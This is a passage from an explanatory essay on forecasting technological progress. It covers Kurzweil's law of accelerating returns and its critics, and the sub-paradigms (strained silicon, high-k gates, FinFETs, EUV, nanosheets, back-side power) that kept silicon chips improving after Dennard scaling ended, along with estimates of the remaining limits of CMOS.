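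The pattern is more convincing as history than as a test. Adner and Kapoor judged an old generation's potential to improve by how much it improved after its rival appeared, but a delay to the rival could itself cause that improvement. When resist problems held up the 193-nanometre machines, the industry moved research back to the 248-nanometre machines. The industry's 1991 plan had expected the 248-nanometre machines to stop at 250 nanometres, but they reached 130. Adner and Kapoor also predicted that technologies in the table's third row would take over suddenly once their problems were solved. Electron beams and X-rays never took over, because G-line machines arrived first.

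Some research on would-be successors helped the technology they were meant to replace. Work on lens materials for 157-nanometre machines produced better lenses for 193-nanometre ones. Electron beams failed to replace light for printing chips, but Semiconductor Digest's *Technology interdependence and the evolution of semiconductor lithography* describes how mask makers adopted them to produce the precise masks that projection machines needed. Part of the return on electron-beam research therefore went to optical lithography.

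### The S-curve as a guide for managers

Defenders of the S-curve can concede that it forecasts badly and still recommend it as a way to think about research spending. Gans and colleagues find this use paradoxical because managers consult the curve to choose a strategy, but its shape depends on their choices. Performance stays flat early on partly because firms choose to explore. The researchers propose treating the curve as the outer edge of what different strategies could achieve.

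The main example given by Gans and colleagues compares two electric-car companies that both relied on lithium-ion batteries. Better Place built stations to swap the batteries available at the time, sold fewer than 1,500 cars and went into liquidation in 2013. Tesla began with a luxury car and kept developing the batteries, whose cost fell by 90% between 2010 and 2018. The comparison shows that firms can fare very differently with the same technology. It is weaker support for their further suggestion that strategy, not physics, limits performance in the long run, since no strategy could have changed the fixed unit of flux that limited Josephson memory.

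It is sound advice to compare what another year of research would gain in the old technology and in the new one, and not to dismiss the new one because its early results are poor. Neither piece of advice depends on progress following an S-curve. Deciding when to switch, however, requires an estimate of the ceiling, which the lithography experts got wrong.

Adner and Kapoor suggest a more modest forecast: sometimes one can say when a replacement will not happen, because a new technology cannot take over before the slowest of its supporting technologies is ready. If a network of hydrogen stations will take decades, it matters little whether fuel cells for cars need four more years or eight. By the same reasoning, IBM's managers could be sure that no Josephson computer would go on sale until the memory chip worked, however fast the logic circuits became.

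## The claim that computing paradigms succeed one another smoothly, 1988 to 2026

Each technology's S-curve ends in a plateau. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that computing as a whole avoids the plateau because a new paradigm takes over each time an old one nears its limit. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec plotted the computing power that a dollar had bought since about 1900 and found that growth had continued through several changes of technology. Kurzweil generalized this into a law and used it to forecast what would follow the silicon chip.

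### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted the speed per $1,000, adjusted for inflation, of 49 well-known calculators and computers. He divided them into five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. On a logarithmic chart, where growth at a constant rate makes a straight line, the machines followed an upward curve. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and by 2001 it was doubling about every year.

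Kurzweil argues in his law of accelerating returns that people use each generation of technology to build the next, so progress accelerates. In his account, a single paradigm follows an S-curve and flattens, but a new one then restores the growth.

Kurzweil's strongest version of the argument is in a talk that the online magazine Edge published in the early 2000s. He noted that radios and other small markets already used transistors while computers still ran on tubes, so engineers did not have to invent a replacement at the last moment when tubes could shrink no further. He added that once engineers see a limit coming, they put more research into alternatives. If he is right, old and new technologies should overlap for a long time.

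Kurzweil (2007) also explained why the curve should be smooth. He argued that the combined progress of many companies and projects is regular even though each one is unpredictable, just as the pressure of a gas is highly predictable even though nobody can predict the path of a single molecule.

Kurzweil expected the sixth paradigm to be three-dimensional molecular computing, which would fill a volume as the brain does, unlike flat chips. His favourite candidate was circuits made of carbon nanotubes, which are cylinders of carbon atoms about a nanometre wide. He estimated that a cubic inch of them would be a million times more powerful than a human brain. In a 2024 TED talk, he restated the long-run trend as a 75-quadrillion-fold increase over 85 years in the computation a dollar buys. That is 56 doublings, or one every 18 months on average.

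### Where the acceleration comes from in Kurzweil's model

Kurzweil's equations contain no paradigms. They use V for computation per dollar, W for knowledge of how to build computers, and N for spending on computation:

V = c₁ · W

dW/dt = c₂ · N · V

Better knowledge makes computers cheaper, and people gain knowledge in proportion to the computation they buy. Combining the two lines gives

growth rate of V = c₁ · c₂ · N

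*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005) first works through the case of constant spending, in which V grows exponentially. If spending grows exponentially, so does the growth rate of V. This is the double exponential that Kurzweil saw in his chart, and in the model it comes entirely from the growth in spending.

The model also assumes falling research productivity. If research effort S is the computation that people buy, N × V, then the growth rate is proportional to S/V. This is the growth equation with λ = 1 and β = 1, so r is 1, well below the 5 or so that Bloom and colleagues' figures imply for chip density. Kurzweil's "accelerating returns" are therefore compatible with steadily worsening returns to research.

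Kurzweil's own figures do not fit the model. In 2007 he reported that spending on information technology had grown by 18% a year, after inflation, for 45 years. That is about a 1,700-fold increase, so the growth rate of V should have risen by the same factor. In the formula he fitted to the twentieth-century machines, that rate rises only 1.7-fold over 45 years. Either most of the extra spending did nothing to speed up progress, or progress became harder far more quickly than the model allows.

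### Tuomi's objection and Kurzweil's reply

In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), Tuomi traced how the meaning of Moore's Law, the best-known part of the trend, had changed. In 1965 it referred to the number of components on the chips with the lowest cost per component, which doubled every year. By 1975 it referred to the number on the most complex chips, which doubled every two years. In the 1980s people began to quote a doubling time of 18 months, and in the 1990s they applied that figure to processor power and then to computing power at a fixed cost.

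Tuomi, who concluded that Moore's law "never was valid," also rechecked the chip Moore had used to confirm his forecast in 1975. Moore plotted the chip, a 16,384-bit memory, at about 32,000 components, then did his calculations as if it had 64,000. Intel's first 64-kilobit device came out in 1979. The error is only one doubling in sixteen, but the freedom to change the definition is more serious, because people who choose the measure afterwards can usually find one that fits the forecast.

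In *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, Rieber quotes Kurzweil's published reply to Tuomi. Kurzweil wrote that if Tuomi were right, two of the computers he had used had never existed. One was a machine he used at MIT in 1967, which cost several million dollars and ran a quarter of a million instructions a second. The other was a machine he had recently bought for $2,000, which ran a billion instructions a second. He accused Tuomi of trying to prove that progress was linear.

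Tuomi had not claimed that. As Rieber points out, Tuomi used "exponential" strictly, to mean growing at a constant rate, while Kurzweil used it loosely. The gain between the two computers is roughly eight-million-fold if the older one cost $4 million. But an exponential curve fits any two rising points, so two computers cannot show whether the rate of growth was constant, rising or falling.

Rieber also found that some trends had broken. The capacity of memory chips quadrupled every three years for two decades, doubled every two years from 1998, and then doubled only once between 2006 and 2010. Hard-drive prices stopped falling after floods damaged factories in Thailand in 2011. Computation per dollar was still growing exponentially when Rieber wrote.

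### Modis and the gaps between S-curves

The physicist Theodore Modis accepted that technologies follow one another in S-curves but denied that this leads to endless growth. *There Will Be No Singularity* (Modis, 2011) argued that slow periods separate the curves. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) added that a series of S-curves can lie inside a larger one. Chemists, for example, discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and then there were no more to find.

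Modis also tried to calculate how much growth remained. If an exponential and a logistic curve start out together, the exponential is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − p) when the logistic curve has reached a share p of its ceiling. At p = 13% the gap is 15%, which observers should notice, so a trend that still looks exponential has reached less than 13% of its ceiling. Modis argued that a trend below 10% is too small to affect society much, like a seedling that a rabbit might eat. He concluded that today's important trends must lie between 10% and 13%, with seven- to tenfold growth left.

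The upper figure follows from the mathematics, but the lower one rests on an analogy, and computing could have transformed society at a millionth of its ceiling. The rates Coyle and Hampton measured imply that the price-performance of graphics processors rose about 14-fold between 2011 and 2022, already more than Modis allowed. Modis also expected the number of transistors on a processor to grow at most eightfold before levelling off in the late 2020s. Intel's Poulson processor, the latest on his chart, had 3.1 billion transistors, and Apple's M3 Max of 2023 has 92 billion, about 30 times as many.

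Modis was right that growth would slow. Koomey (2026), in *What's next for computing?*, reports that CPU transistor counts up to 2025 show Moore's Law slowing. But Modis also expected the slow periods between curves to last about as long as the fast ones, and they do not appear where his theory puts them. In Nordhaus's series, progress was nearly as fast in the decade when computers moved to transistors as in the decade before, and the slowest post-war decade came after the microprocessor arrived.

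### Testing the shape of the curve

*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, by Nagy, Farmer, Trancik and Gonzales (2011), tested the shape of the trend statistically. Its six data series cover calculations per second, information storage and information transmission, each with and without an adjustment for cost. Five of the series begin in the nineteenth century. The researchers kept only machines that beat every earlier one. They also allowed for the way machines close together in time tend to fall on the same side of the trend, which ordinary curve-fitting ignores.

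They compared four curves.

| Curve | What happens to the doubling time | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | stays the same | steady growth |
| Hyperbolic | shrinks by the same amount each year | infinite performance at a definite date |
| Double exponential | shrinks by the same percentage each year | ever faster growth, but never infinite |
| Piecewise exponential | changes once | steady growth at a new rate |

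The simple exponential failed in all six series because doubling times had become shorter. This supports Kurzweil's observation that growth had sped up, but not his particular curve, the double exponential. On a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, the piecewise curve did better than the hyperbolic one in five series, and the double exponential did worse than the hyperbolic one in four. All these differences were too small to establish which curve is right. The curves almost coincide over the period of the data but diverge widely beyond it.

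The hyperbolic curve eventually reaches infinite values, which are physically impossible, so if that curve is right, the trend must break at some point. The researchers could not say when, because the estimated dates were too uncertain. Nordhaus had interpreted a break in the 1940s as a technological revolution, but they declined to interpret the break in their piecewise curve that way.

None of the four curves has a separate segment for each paradigm, so the test can't show whether successions keep growth going. The data come from a collection published in 2006, so they miss the years when the annual fall in the cost of CPU computing slowed from 45% to 3%. Both accelerating curves predict that the fall would speed up.

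### Whether each paradigm ran out of steam first

A chart in Kurzweil's 2001 essay is headed "Each time one paradigm runs out of steam, another picks up the pace". This implies that at every transition the old technology had stalled and progress became faster afterwards. The table compares both claims with the evidence. Its yearly rates are logarithmic, and those in the last column come from Nordhaus's price-performance series.

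| Transition | Had the old technology stalled? | Where it fell short | Progress afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromechanical calculators to relays, from 1937 | Perhaps. Costs fell by 3% a year or less, but had never fallen faster | Slow moving parts | Too few relay computers to measure |
| Relays to vacuum tubes, 1940s | No. Relay computers were less than ten years old | The relay's moving arm, already near its top speed | Rose to 45% a year, with wartime funding |
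| Vacuum tubes to transistors, 1953–1960 | No. Energy efficiency was doubling about every 1.35 years | Heat and failures in large machines | Almost unchanged, at 43% |
| Separate transistors to integrated circuits, 1961 to about 1970 | No. Transistor prices were falling by about 28% a year | Joints made by hand | Slowed to 36%, then 22% |
| Integrated circuits to a successor | Partly. Costs fell 3% a year for CPUs in 2015–2022, but about 40% for AI chips in 2023–2025 | Heat and the difficulty of further shrinking | No successor yet |

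No completed transition clearly both followed a stall and brought faster progress. The move to relays comes closest to following a stall, but electromechanical calculators had been improving slowly all along, rather than slowing down after a faster period. Only the move to tubes brought faster progress.

Kurzweil could instead make the weaker claim that engineers foresaw a limit and looked for a way around it. This fits the integrated circuit well, since the number of hand-made joints was a widely recognised problem. But the tube and the transistor came from radio and telephone research, not from efforts to overcome a limit in computing, so the claim fits those earlier transitions poorly. IBM's Josephson project, which failed, is the clearest case of engineers foreseeing a limit and funding a successor.

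### How much four transitions can show

A rule based on four cases can easily describe accidents of those cases instead of a pattern that will recur. Suppose each transition is an independent trial with the same chance that a successor arrives in time. If that chance were 47%, four successes out of four would happen one time in twenty. With the six successions in Nordhaus's list, the corresponding chance is 61%. Even taken at face value, the record is compatible with roughly even odds that silicon gets a timely successor.

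The claim that computing paradigms succeed one another smoothly should not be taken at face value. Anyone who charts these paradigms today already has a modern computer, so the chart can only pass through technologies that were replaced in time.

People also choose the boundaries between paradigms after the fact. In *Postscript Re* (2000), the computer scientist Lanier asked whether such trends merely connect arbitrarily selected milestones. Kurzweil counts the integrated circuit as a new paradigm but not the change from bipolar circuits to CMOS, even though that change got around a limit. The investor Steve Jurvetson, who defended and updated the chart in *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), told the researchers behind the 2011 tests that selecting segments of the curve is "a post-hoc human judgment" and too tempting a source of bias.

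Critics also accuse Kurzweil of picking favourable examples, though *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity Is Near* notes that the charge is much less useful without specifics. His chart is a specific case. According to STVP's *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology* (2024), its dots are the price-performance leaders of their day, and other products fall somewhere below them. This is a fair way to show the best computer a buyer could get, but a poor way to judge how reliably new paradigms appear, because it omits technologies such as Josephson computers and optical processors.

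The unit of performance also changes along the curve, as in Nordhaus's index. Kurzweil's figures for 2000 onwards assume the simpler calculations that neural networks use. He estimated that these were at least 100 times cheaper and that this change alone was worth about six years of progress. Moving from CPUs to graphics processors has a similar effect, since after 2015 the cost of computing fell about six times as fast on graphics processors as on CPUs. The move is reasonable for buyers who run AI programs, but a curve that always follows the fastest-improving kind of calculation will seldom flatten, even if progress on other kinds slows.

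The chart's horizontal axis shows the date, not research effort, so the chart cannot show returns to research. Moore's law makes cost depend on time, while Wright's law makes it depend on total past production. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) found in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* that the two laws give almost the same forecasts when production grows exponentially. A smooth curve over time may therefore reflect smoothly growing effort, in which case it would bend if effort stopped growing.

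Kurzweil's comparison with a gas has a similar weakness. A gas is predictable because it contains so many molecules. Thousands of small improvements within one paradigm may average out in the same way, but four successions are too few to average. Shared targets could also make progress smooth. Mollick (2006) describes how companies used Moore's Law to set production goals, which then seemed to confirm the law. However, he also found that popular praise for the law did not fit well with its actual performance. No such target covered the change from relays to tubes.

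Kurzweil's forecast named several technologies that might follow the chip, but the economist Arnold Kling objected that Kurzweil gave no reason why they should improve at the chip's pace. Economists consider it dangerous to extrapolate a trend through a change in the structure that produced it, such as a change of computing paradigm.

### The forecasts against the record

In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that Moore's Law would end "no later than the year 2019" and that three-dimensional computing would take over. Moore's Law has slowed, as Koomey's data show, but almost every computer in December 2026 still uses silicon integrated circuits. Manufacturers now stack chips and memory in layers, and Kurzweil listed three-dimensional silicon among the possibilities, so he deserves some credit for the direction. But these stacks are still integrated circuits, not the molecular computers he expected.

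Kurzweil's forecast for nanotubes was more specific. He said in late 2007 that a nanotube circuit was "due to hit the market next year", but none did. Researchers at Stanford University first demonstrated a complete nanotube computer in 2013, and it had 178 transistors.

He had also told his Edge audience that computer scientists now universally believed molecular computing was feasible and would arrive well before Moore's Law ended. Trade journalists were less confident. In May 2002, *Moore's Law hitting the wall in 10 years* (Finney, 2002) relayed an *EE Times* report that CMOS would hit a wall in about a decade with its "successor nowhere in sight". The report was right that no successor was near, but CMOS did not hit a wall in that time.

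Kurzweil's 2005 book used an industry roadmap to project the growth of processor clock speeds to 2016, but according to Rieber, the exponential trend had already broken down in 2004.

His long-run forecast of price-performance did much better. The formula in the 2001 essay is

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The 2001 formula gives a gain of 17.7 orders of magnitude from 1939 to 2024. The 75-quadrillion-fold gain in Kurzweil's TED talk is 16.9 orders of magnitude, which is lower by a factor of about seven. Only the last seven orders of magnitude were a forecast, since the rest had already happened by 2001. Even so, few technological forecasts come that close after more than twenty years.

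The formula wrongly predicted continuing acceleration, with the doubling time falling from 14 months in 2000 to 11 months in 2024. The price-performance of AI chips doubled about every 21 months at the rate Epoch AI measured for 2023 to 2025. CPUs would take 23 years to double theirs at Coyle and Hampton's average rate for 2015 to 2022.

The acceleration can reappear under a different measure. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on AI tests has fallen 13-fold a year over the past five years, about six times as fast as the cost of computation. Only a small part of that fall comes from cheaper chips, and most comes from better AI models and software, which run on the same silicon.

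## How silicon chips kept improving after simple shrinking ended, 2000 to 2026

Dennard's rules, under which smaller transistors were also faster and used less energy, stopped working in the mid-2000s, although transistors could still shrink. Chipmakers have since kept improving chips through a series of sub-paradigms based on new materials, transistor shapes and tools. If each of these raised the returns to research again, those returns could be restored repeatedly without replacing silicon.

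### Why Dennard scaling ended

An MOS transistor never turns off completely. Heat gives a few electrons enough energy to cross the channel even when the gate should block them. This leakage depends exponentially on the threshold voltage V_th, the gate voltage at which the transistor turns on:

leakage ∝ 10^(−V_th/S), where S is at least (kT/q) · ln 10

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and q is the charge of an electron. At room temperature S is at least 60 millivolts, and in a transistor at that minimum, each 60 millivolts taken off the threshold multiplies leakage by ten. The size of the transistor does not affect this minimum.

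Dennard's rules require the threshold voltage to fall along with every other voltage. Lowering it increases leakage, which did little harm while leakage was tiny. By the 90-nanometre generation of 2003, leakage had become a significant part of a fast chip's power, according to *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006). Lowering both the threshold and the supply voltage further would have raised total power for the same performance. Lowering only the supply voltage would have slowed the transistors, because their speed depends on how far the supply exceeds the threshold.

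Supply voltage therefore stopped following the trend. The engineer Chenming Hu gave the figures in IEEE Spectrum's *The Origins of Intel's New Transistor, and Its Future* (2011). The last column of the table uses the rule that switching power rises with the square of the voltage.

| Generation | Supply voltage on the old trend | Actual supply voltage | Power compared with the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
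| 250 nm | 2.5 V | 2.5 V | 1.0 |
| 180 nm | 1.8 V | 1.8 V | 1.0 |
| 130 nm | 1.3 V | 1.3 V | 1.0 |
| 90 nm | 0.9 V | 1.2 V | 1.8 |
| 45 nm | 0.45 V | 0.9 V | 4.0 |

Chips were already hot by then. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues report in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that the power density of microprocessors had risen 30-fold since the mid-1980s, mainly because designers had doubled clock speeds with each generation. Faster transistors alone would have allowed only about a 1.4-fold increase. With voltage held constant, continuing to shrink and speed up the circuits would have doubled power density every generation.

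Designers stopped raising clock speeds, a break that Rieber dates to 2004 and The Shape of Code to 2007. Designers used the extra transistors to put more processors on each chip, because two processors at half speed can run at a lower voltage than one at full speed and so use less power for the same work. Dennard and his co-authors calculated that after two more generations of shrinking, a chip could hold four times as many processors at the same total power, each about 32% faster. Under the original scaling rules, each would have been twice as fast.

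### Strained silicon and a new gate

Strained silicon was the first of the new sub-paradigms to reach production. Electrons move more easily through a silicon crystal if its atoms are about 1% further apart than normal, and holes move more easily if the crystal is squeezed. Straining the crystal in these ways lets a transistor carry more current without being any smaller.

Research on strained channels began around 1992, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Usage of strained silicon for high-speed transistors* (2019). Researchers first grew silicon on silicon-germanium, whose atoms are more widely spaced. This made electrons about 60% more mobile, but the wafers were expensive and had crystal defects.

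Intel found a cheaper method partly by accident, as its engineer Mark Bohr recounts in *The Invention of Uniaxial Strained Silicon Transistors at Intel*. In the 1990s its researchers put silicon-germanium into the source and drain of p-type transistors to reduce electrical resistance. The transistors carried more current than the models predicted, and the team eventually realised that the new material was squeezing the channel. In n-type transistors, Intel stretched the channel with a thick layer of silicon nitride on top. It shipped the first products with strained transistors in 2003. Strain improved the performance of n-type transistors by more than 10% and of p-type ones by more than 25%.

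The insulator under the gate was a separate problem. By 2003 it was 1.2 nanometres thick, or about five atoms, and electrons were leaking through it by quantum tunnelling. *The High-k Solution* (Bohr, Chau and colleagues, 2007) reports that this leakage grew about 100-fold between the 2001 and 2003 generations. Intel did not thin the insulator in the next generation.

The gate's control over the channel depends on its capacitance, which is proportional to k/t, where t is the insulator's thickness and k measures how strongly the insulating material responds to an electric field. Silicon dioxide has a k of about 4. A material with a higher k can be thicker, and so leak less, while giving the gate the same control. Physics Today's *Semiconductor industry switches to hafnium-based transistors* suggests that Intel's hafnium compound had a k six to eight times that of silicon dioxide.

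Finding a usable material took about a decade of work:

1. Intel and other companies began searching in the mid-1990s. For Intel's first two years of tests, every candidate trapped stray charges.
2. Intel's researchers traced the traps to uneven surfaces. They switched to atomic layer deposition, which builds up a film one layer of atoms at a time.
3. The new insulator then worked badly with the usual silicon gate. Its vibrations slowed the electrons in the channel, and the transistors needed too much voltage to turn on.
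4. Metal gates solved both problems, but n-type and p-type transistors needed different metals.

Intel made the first complete transistors of this kind in 2003 and put them into production in 2007, in its 45-nanometre generation. Gate leakage fell more than tenfold. Compared with the previous generation, designers could get 25% more current at the same source-to-drain leakage, or less than a fifth of that leakage at the same current. Bohr and colleagues wrote that transistors could have kept shrinking without the change, but would have worked little better than before and used more power.

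### Fin-shaped transistors

As the channel became shorter, the gate also became less able to turn it off. The gate on a flat transistor controls the silicon just beneath it, but current can leak through the silicon deeper down. In a fin-shaped transistor, or FinFET, the channel is a thin upright ridge and the gate covers three sides of it, so no part of the channel is far from the gate.

Hitachi researchers demonstrated the idea in 1989, according to IEEE, the engineers' professional association. Hu's group at the University of California, Berkeley, then developed it under a 1997 contract from DARPA, the US military's research agency. The team of three professors and eleven students and visiting researchers published a working device in 1999. Intel invited them to visit within months, but did not begin production until 2011. According to an IEEE award booklet (2020), Hu explained the delay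 by saying that the flat transistor "was not broken yet".

*Intel's Revolutionary 22 nm Transistor Technology* (Bohr and Mistry, 2011) reports that Intel's 22-nanometre transistors with fins switched 37% faster than its flat 32-nanometre transistors at low voltage and 18% faster at high voltage. At equal speed, they used less than half the active power. The fins added 2 to 3% to the cost of processing a wafer, while a rival design that placed very thin silicon on an insulator would have added about 10%. The presentation also shows that flat 22-nanometre transistors would have been faster than the 32-nanometre ones, so part of the gain came from the smaller size.

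The effect on leakage can be much larger. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, consider a chip with 80 billion transistors, as many as Nvidia's H100, a 2022 AI chip. If each transistor leaked as much as a typical flat one, the chip would waste about 520 watts while idle. With low-leakage FinFETs, it would waste about a hundredth of a watt. Fast FinFETs leak more because designers give up some of the saving for speed.

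### Extreme-ultraviolet lithography

The next obstacle was printing smaller features. The best machines before 2018 used 193-nanometre light and lenses with a numerical aperture of 1.35. The resolution formula gives a feature width of 40 nanometres for these machines, even with a very low k₁ of 0.28. Chipmakers got below this by splitting a layer's pattern among two or more masks and printing them in turn, which added steps, cost and alignment errors.

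Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. At a numerical aperture of 0.33 and a less demanding k₁ of 0.32, it can print features about 13 nanometres wide in a single exposure. But air and glass absorb this light, so the machines must operate in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. They produce the light by firing lasers at droplets of molten tin, and for years this source was too weak for factory production.

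Researchers at the Japanese company NTT printed the first EUV patterns in 1986. *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, a forecaster's review of an earlier essay on chip scaling, describes how the industry repeatedly put EUV off because multiple masks still worked. Samsung began production with EUV in 2018, and TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, followed in 2019. TSMC's first EUV process fitted 15 to 20% more transistors into the same area than its predecessor.

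### Nanosheets, back-side power and stacked transistors

A gate-all-around transistor covers the one side of the channel that the fin design leaves uncovered. It is usually built as a stack of silicon nanosheets, with gate material above, below and beside each one. Designers can also make the sheets wider or narrower to trade speed against power, whereas with fins they can only add or remove whole fins.

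Toshiba made a transistor with a gate surrounding a silicon pillar in 1988. Samsung reported one with stacked channels in 2003 and put the design into production in 2022. TSMC followed with its N2 process. *TSMC N2 + Next-Gen SoIC, Intel EMIB-T, Meta 3D Stacked Memory, CFET* (Koch and Patel, 2025) describes N2 as 15% faster than the previous process or 30% lower in power, with at least 15% higher density. Building the stacked channels, called nanosheets, requires coating surfaces that face away from the source of the material. Atomic layer deposition, which Intel had introduced for the high-k insulator, can do this.

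Chips have traditionally carried both signals and power in layers of wiring above the transistors. Back-side power delivery moves the power wires to the underside of the wafer, where they can be thicker and so lose less voltage. This also leaves more room for the signal wires. According to the industry's International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), the change should substantially reduce the area of a basic circuit without requiring finer features. The Belgian research centre imec connected working transistors to power wiring on the back in 2022. An Intel test chip of 2023 ran about 6% faster with back-side power, and Intel put the method into production in 2025 in its 18A process, which also uses nanosheets.

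The next planned step is the complementary field-effect transistor, or CFET. CMOS logic pairs p-type and n-type transistors, which currently sit side by side. A CFET stacks them, which Koch and Patel estimate would allow about 1.5 times the density. Manufacturers have to build the upper transistor without damaging the lower one, and make contacts to both through a structure twice as tall. In late 2024 TSMC showed a working inverter, the simplest logic gate, made from a stacked pair. Chipmakers expect production in the early 2030s.

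### What "2 nm" means

Node names such as "2 nm" once roughly matched the size of a feature on the chip, but now they only label successive generations. Ho and colleagues note that the "3 nm" process spaces its gates 48 nanometres apart. The gates of leading transistors are 10 to 20 nanometres long. In the H100, made with a "4 nm" process, the average transistor takes up an area of about 100 by 100 nanometres.

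The names of chip generations also exaggerate progress. If the names were actual lengths, moving from 5 to 3 nanometres would increase density by (5/3)², or 2.8 times. *The pace of progress, 4 years later* reports that the density of the densest chips increased by about 1.35 times. Moving from 3 to 2 nanometres would increase density by 2.25 times, but TSMC reports a little over 1.15 times.

On-chip memory has shrunk less than logic. The cells of SRAM, the fast memory built from ordinary transistors, were the same size in one of TSMC's "3 nm" processes as in its "5 nm" process. At "2 nm", TSMC and Intel expect to fit just under 20% more SRAM in the same area.

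In December 2026 the leading processes in production are TSMC's N2, Intel's 18A and Samsung's "2 nm" process, all of which use nanosheets. Intel was the first to combine nanosheets with back-side power. TSMC scheduled its own version for the second half of 2026.

### Ideas held in reserve

Most of these ideas existed long before chipmakers used them.

| Sub-paradigm | First laboratory result | First production | Years between |
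|---|---|---|---|
| Strained silicon | about 1992; Intel's method by 1999 | 2003 | 11; 4 |
| High-k insulator with metal gate | 2003, after a search from the mid-1990s | 2007 | 4 |
| Fin-shaped transistor | 1989; Berkeley's version in 1999 | 2011 | 22; 12 |
| EUV lithography | 1986 | 2018 | 32 |
| Gate-all-around | 1988; stacked channels in 2003 | 2022 | 34; 19 |
| Back-side power | 2022 | 2025 | 3 |
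| Stacked transistors (CFET) | 2020, at Intel | expected in the early 2030s | 10 or more |

EUV was delayed because it needed a stronger light source, whereas chipmakers put off the fin largely because flat transistors still worked. The waits for high-k and back-side power look short partly because they are counted from nearly complete devices, and the research had begun earlier.

The long wait between research and product makes it hard to say which research produced which gain. O'Reagan and Fleming's *FinFET and Semiconductor Innovation* describes how companies came to rely on networks of academics, military funders and government policymakers. Fourteen people at Berkeley published the device that convinced the industry, but it took a company with its own factories and chip designers to turn it into a product. Because the waits are so long, whatever improves chips in the 2030s has probably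 already appeared in a laboratory.

### How much room is left

Ho and colleagues estimated how much computation CMOS could ever deliver per joule. They added the energy used by transistors to the energy used by wires:

energy per operation = Q · N_T + C · L · N · V²

Q is the energy lost each time a transistor switches, and N_T is the number of switches per operation. C is the wire capacitance per unit length, L is the average wire length, N is the number of wires charged, and V is the supply voltage. The researchers set a range for each at the limit of the technology.

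| Quantity | Most favourable limit | Least favourable limit | Around 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch (joules) | 3 × 10^−20 | 10^−18 | 10^−16 or more for a gate |
| Switches, and wires charged, per 4-bit operation | 30 | 3,000 | – |
| Wire capacitance (picofarads per cm) | 0.2 | 2 | 2 |
| Average wire length (nm) | 12.5 | 190 | about 240 |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 | 0.6 | about 0.7 |

Drawing values at random from these ranges gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule. The researchers divided this by 16 to compare it with 16-bit arithmetic, because the circuitry for multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. The result is about 207 times the efficiency of the H100. One standard deviation is a factor of five, which gives a range of about 40 to 1,000 times.

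A 207-fold gain is 7.7 doublings. Chips would reach the ceiling in the early 2040s if they kept doubling every 2.7 years, the recent pace for graphics processors. The calculation assumes ordinary CMOS, in which each switching operation turns the stored energy into heat.

The ceiling also limits price-performance. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 and the electricity it uses over five years at about $3,000. Even if the chip were free, the cost of computing would fall only about elevenfold. With a 207-fold gain in efficiency as well, price-performance could improve a little over 2,000-fold, or about eleven doublings, unless electricity becomes cheaper.

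An earlier model, Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, predicts less further improvement. It uses data on 1,948 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and explains their performance by transistor size and the number of processing cores. In the model, transistors keep shrinking on trend until they reach a limit of roughly 0.7 to 3 nanometres. The number of cores then grows until each core has the minimum number of transistors it needs to be useful. Performance levels off between 2027 and 2035 at 10^14 to 10^15 32-bit operations per second. The H100 already performs about 6.7 × 10^13, so the remaining gain would be between 1.5-fold and 15-fold.

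This model deserves less weight than the energy estimate. It measures transistor size by node name, which has fallen much faster than real dimensions. Epoch AI found that node names and real dimensions had tracked each other closely in the past, but a trend in names cannot show when transistors will reach a physical limit. The model also leaves out stacked chips and the specialised circuits that do most AI arithmetic. It therefore estimates the limit for only one kind of flat chip, whereas the energy estimate applies to any ordinary CMOS processor.

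### Limits that moved and limits that held

Both estimates follow a long series of predictions that proved too pessimistic. In 1996, when the industry was making 250-nanometre transistors, the general view was that transistors could not work below 100 nanometres. In the early 2000s the industry's roadmap predicted that leakage would dominate processors' power use by the end of the decade, but one 2014 study put leakage's share below 2%. IEEE Spectrum (2011) predicted that three-dimensional transistors, which use raised fins, would add at least six years to Moore's Law, and they remained the leading design for more than ten.

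The most recent example is a silicon transistor with a 6-nanometre gate, which Intel showed in late 2024. It turned off almost as sharply as theory allows. Engineers had thought silicon impractical for gates shorter than about 10 nanometres, because electrons would tunnel through the channel. Many roadmaps therefore included a switch in the 2030s to materials only a few atoms thick. Koch and Patel expect Intel's result to delay that switch, since chipmakers will not take on a difficult new material while silicon still works.

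But some predicted limits held. No later sub-paradigm has removed the limit on threshold voltage that Dennard identified in 1974. Like the limit on Josephson memory, it comes from basic physics. Between the mid-1990s and 2003, the supply voltage fell from 5 volts to 1.2, which alone cut switching energy 17-fold. Over the next two decades it fell only to about 0.7 volts, which cut switching energy another threefold. Hu also correctly predicted that flat transistors would fail soon after 25 nanometres.

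The roadmap has also been too optimistic. Its date for wires with a half-pitch (half the distance from one wire to the next) of 8 nanometres has slipped from 2028 to 2033. The IRDS attributes part of the delay to better circuit layouts and packaging, which reduced the need for finer wires. *The pace of progress, 4 years later* leaves open whether the delay is a plateau or a sign that engineers keep finding easier improvements. The stalled SRAM cells are evidence for a plateau, because better layouts have done little for them.

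### Small resets or a slowing trend

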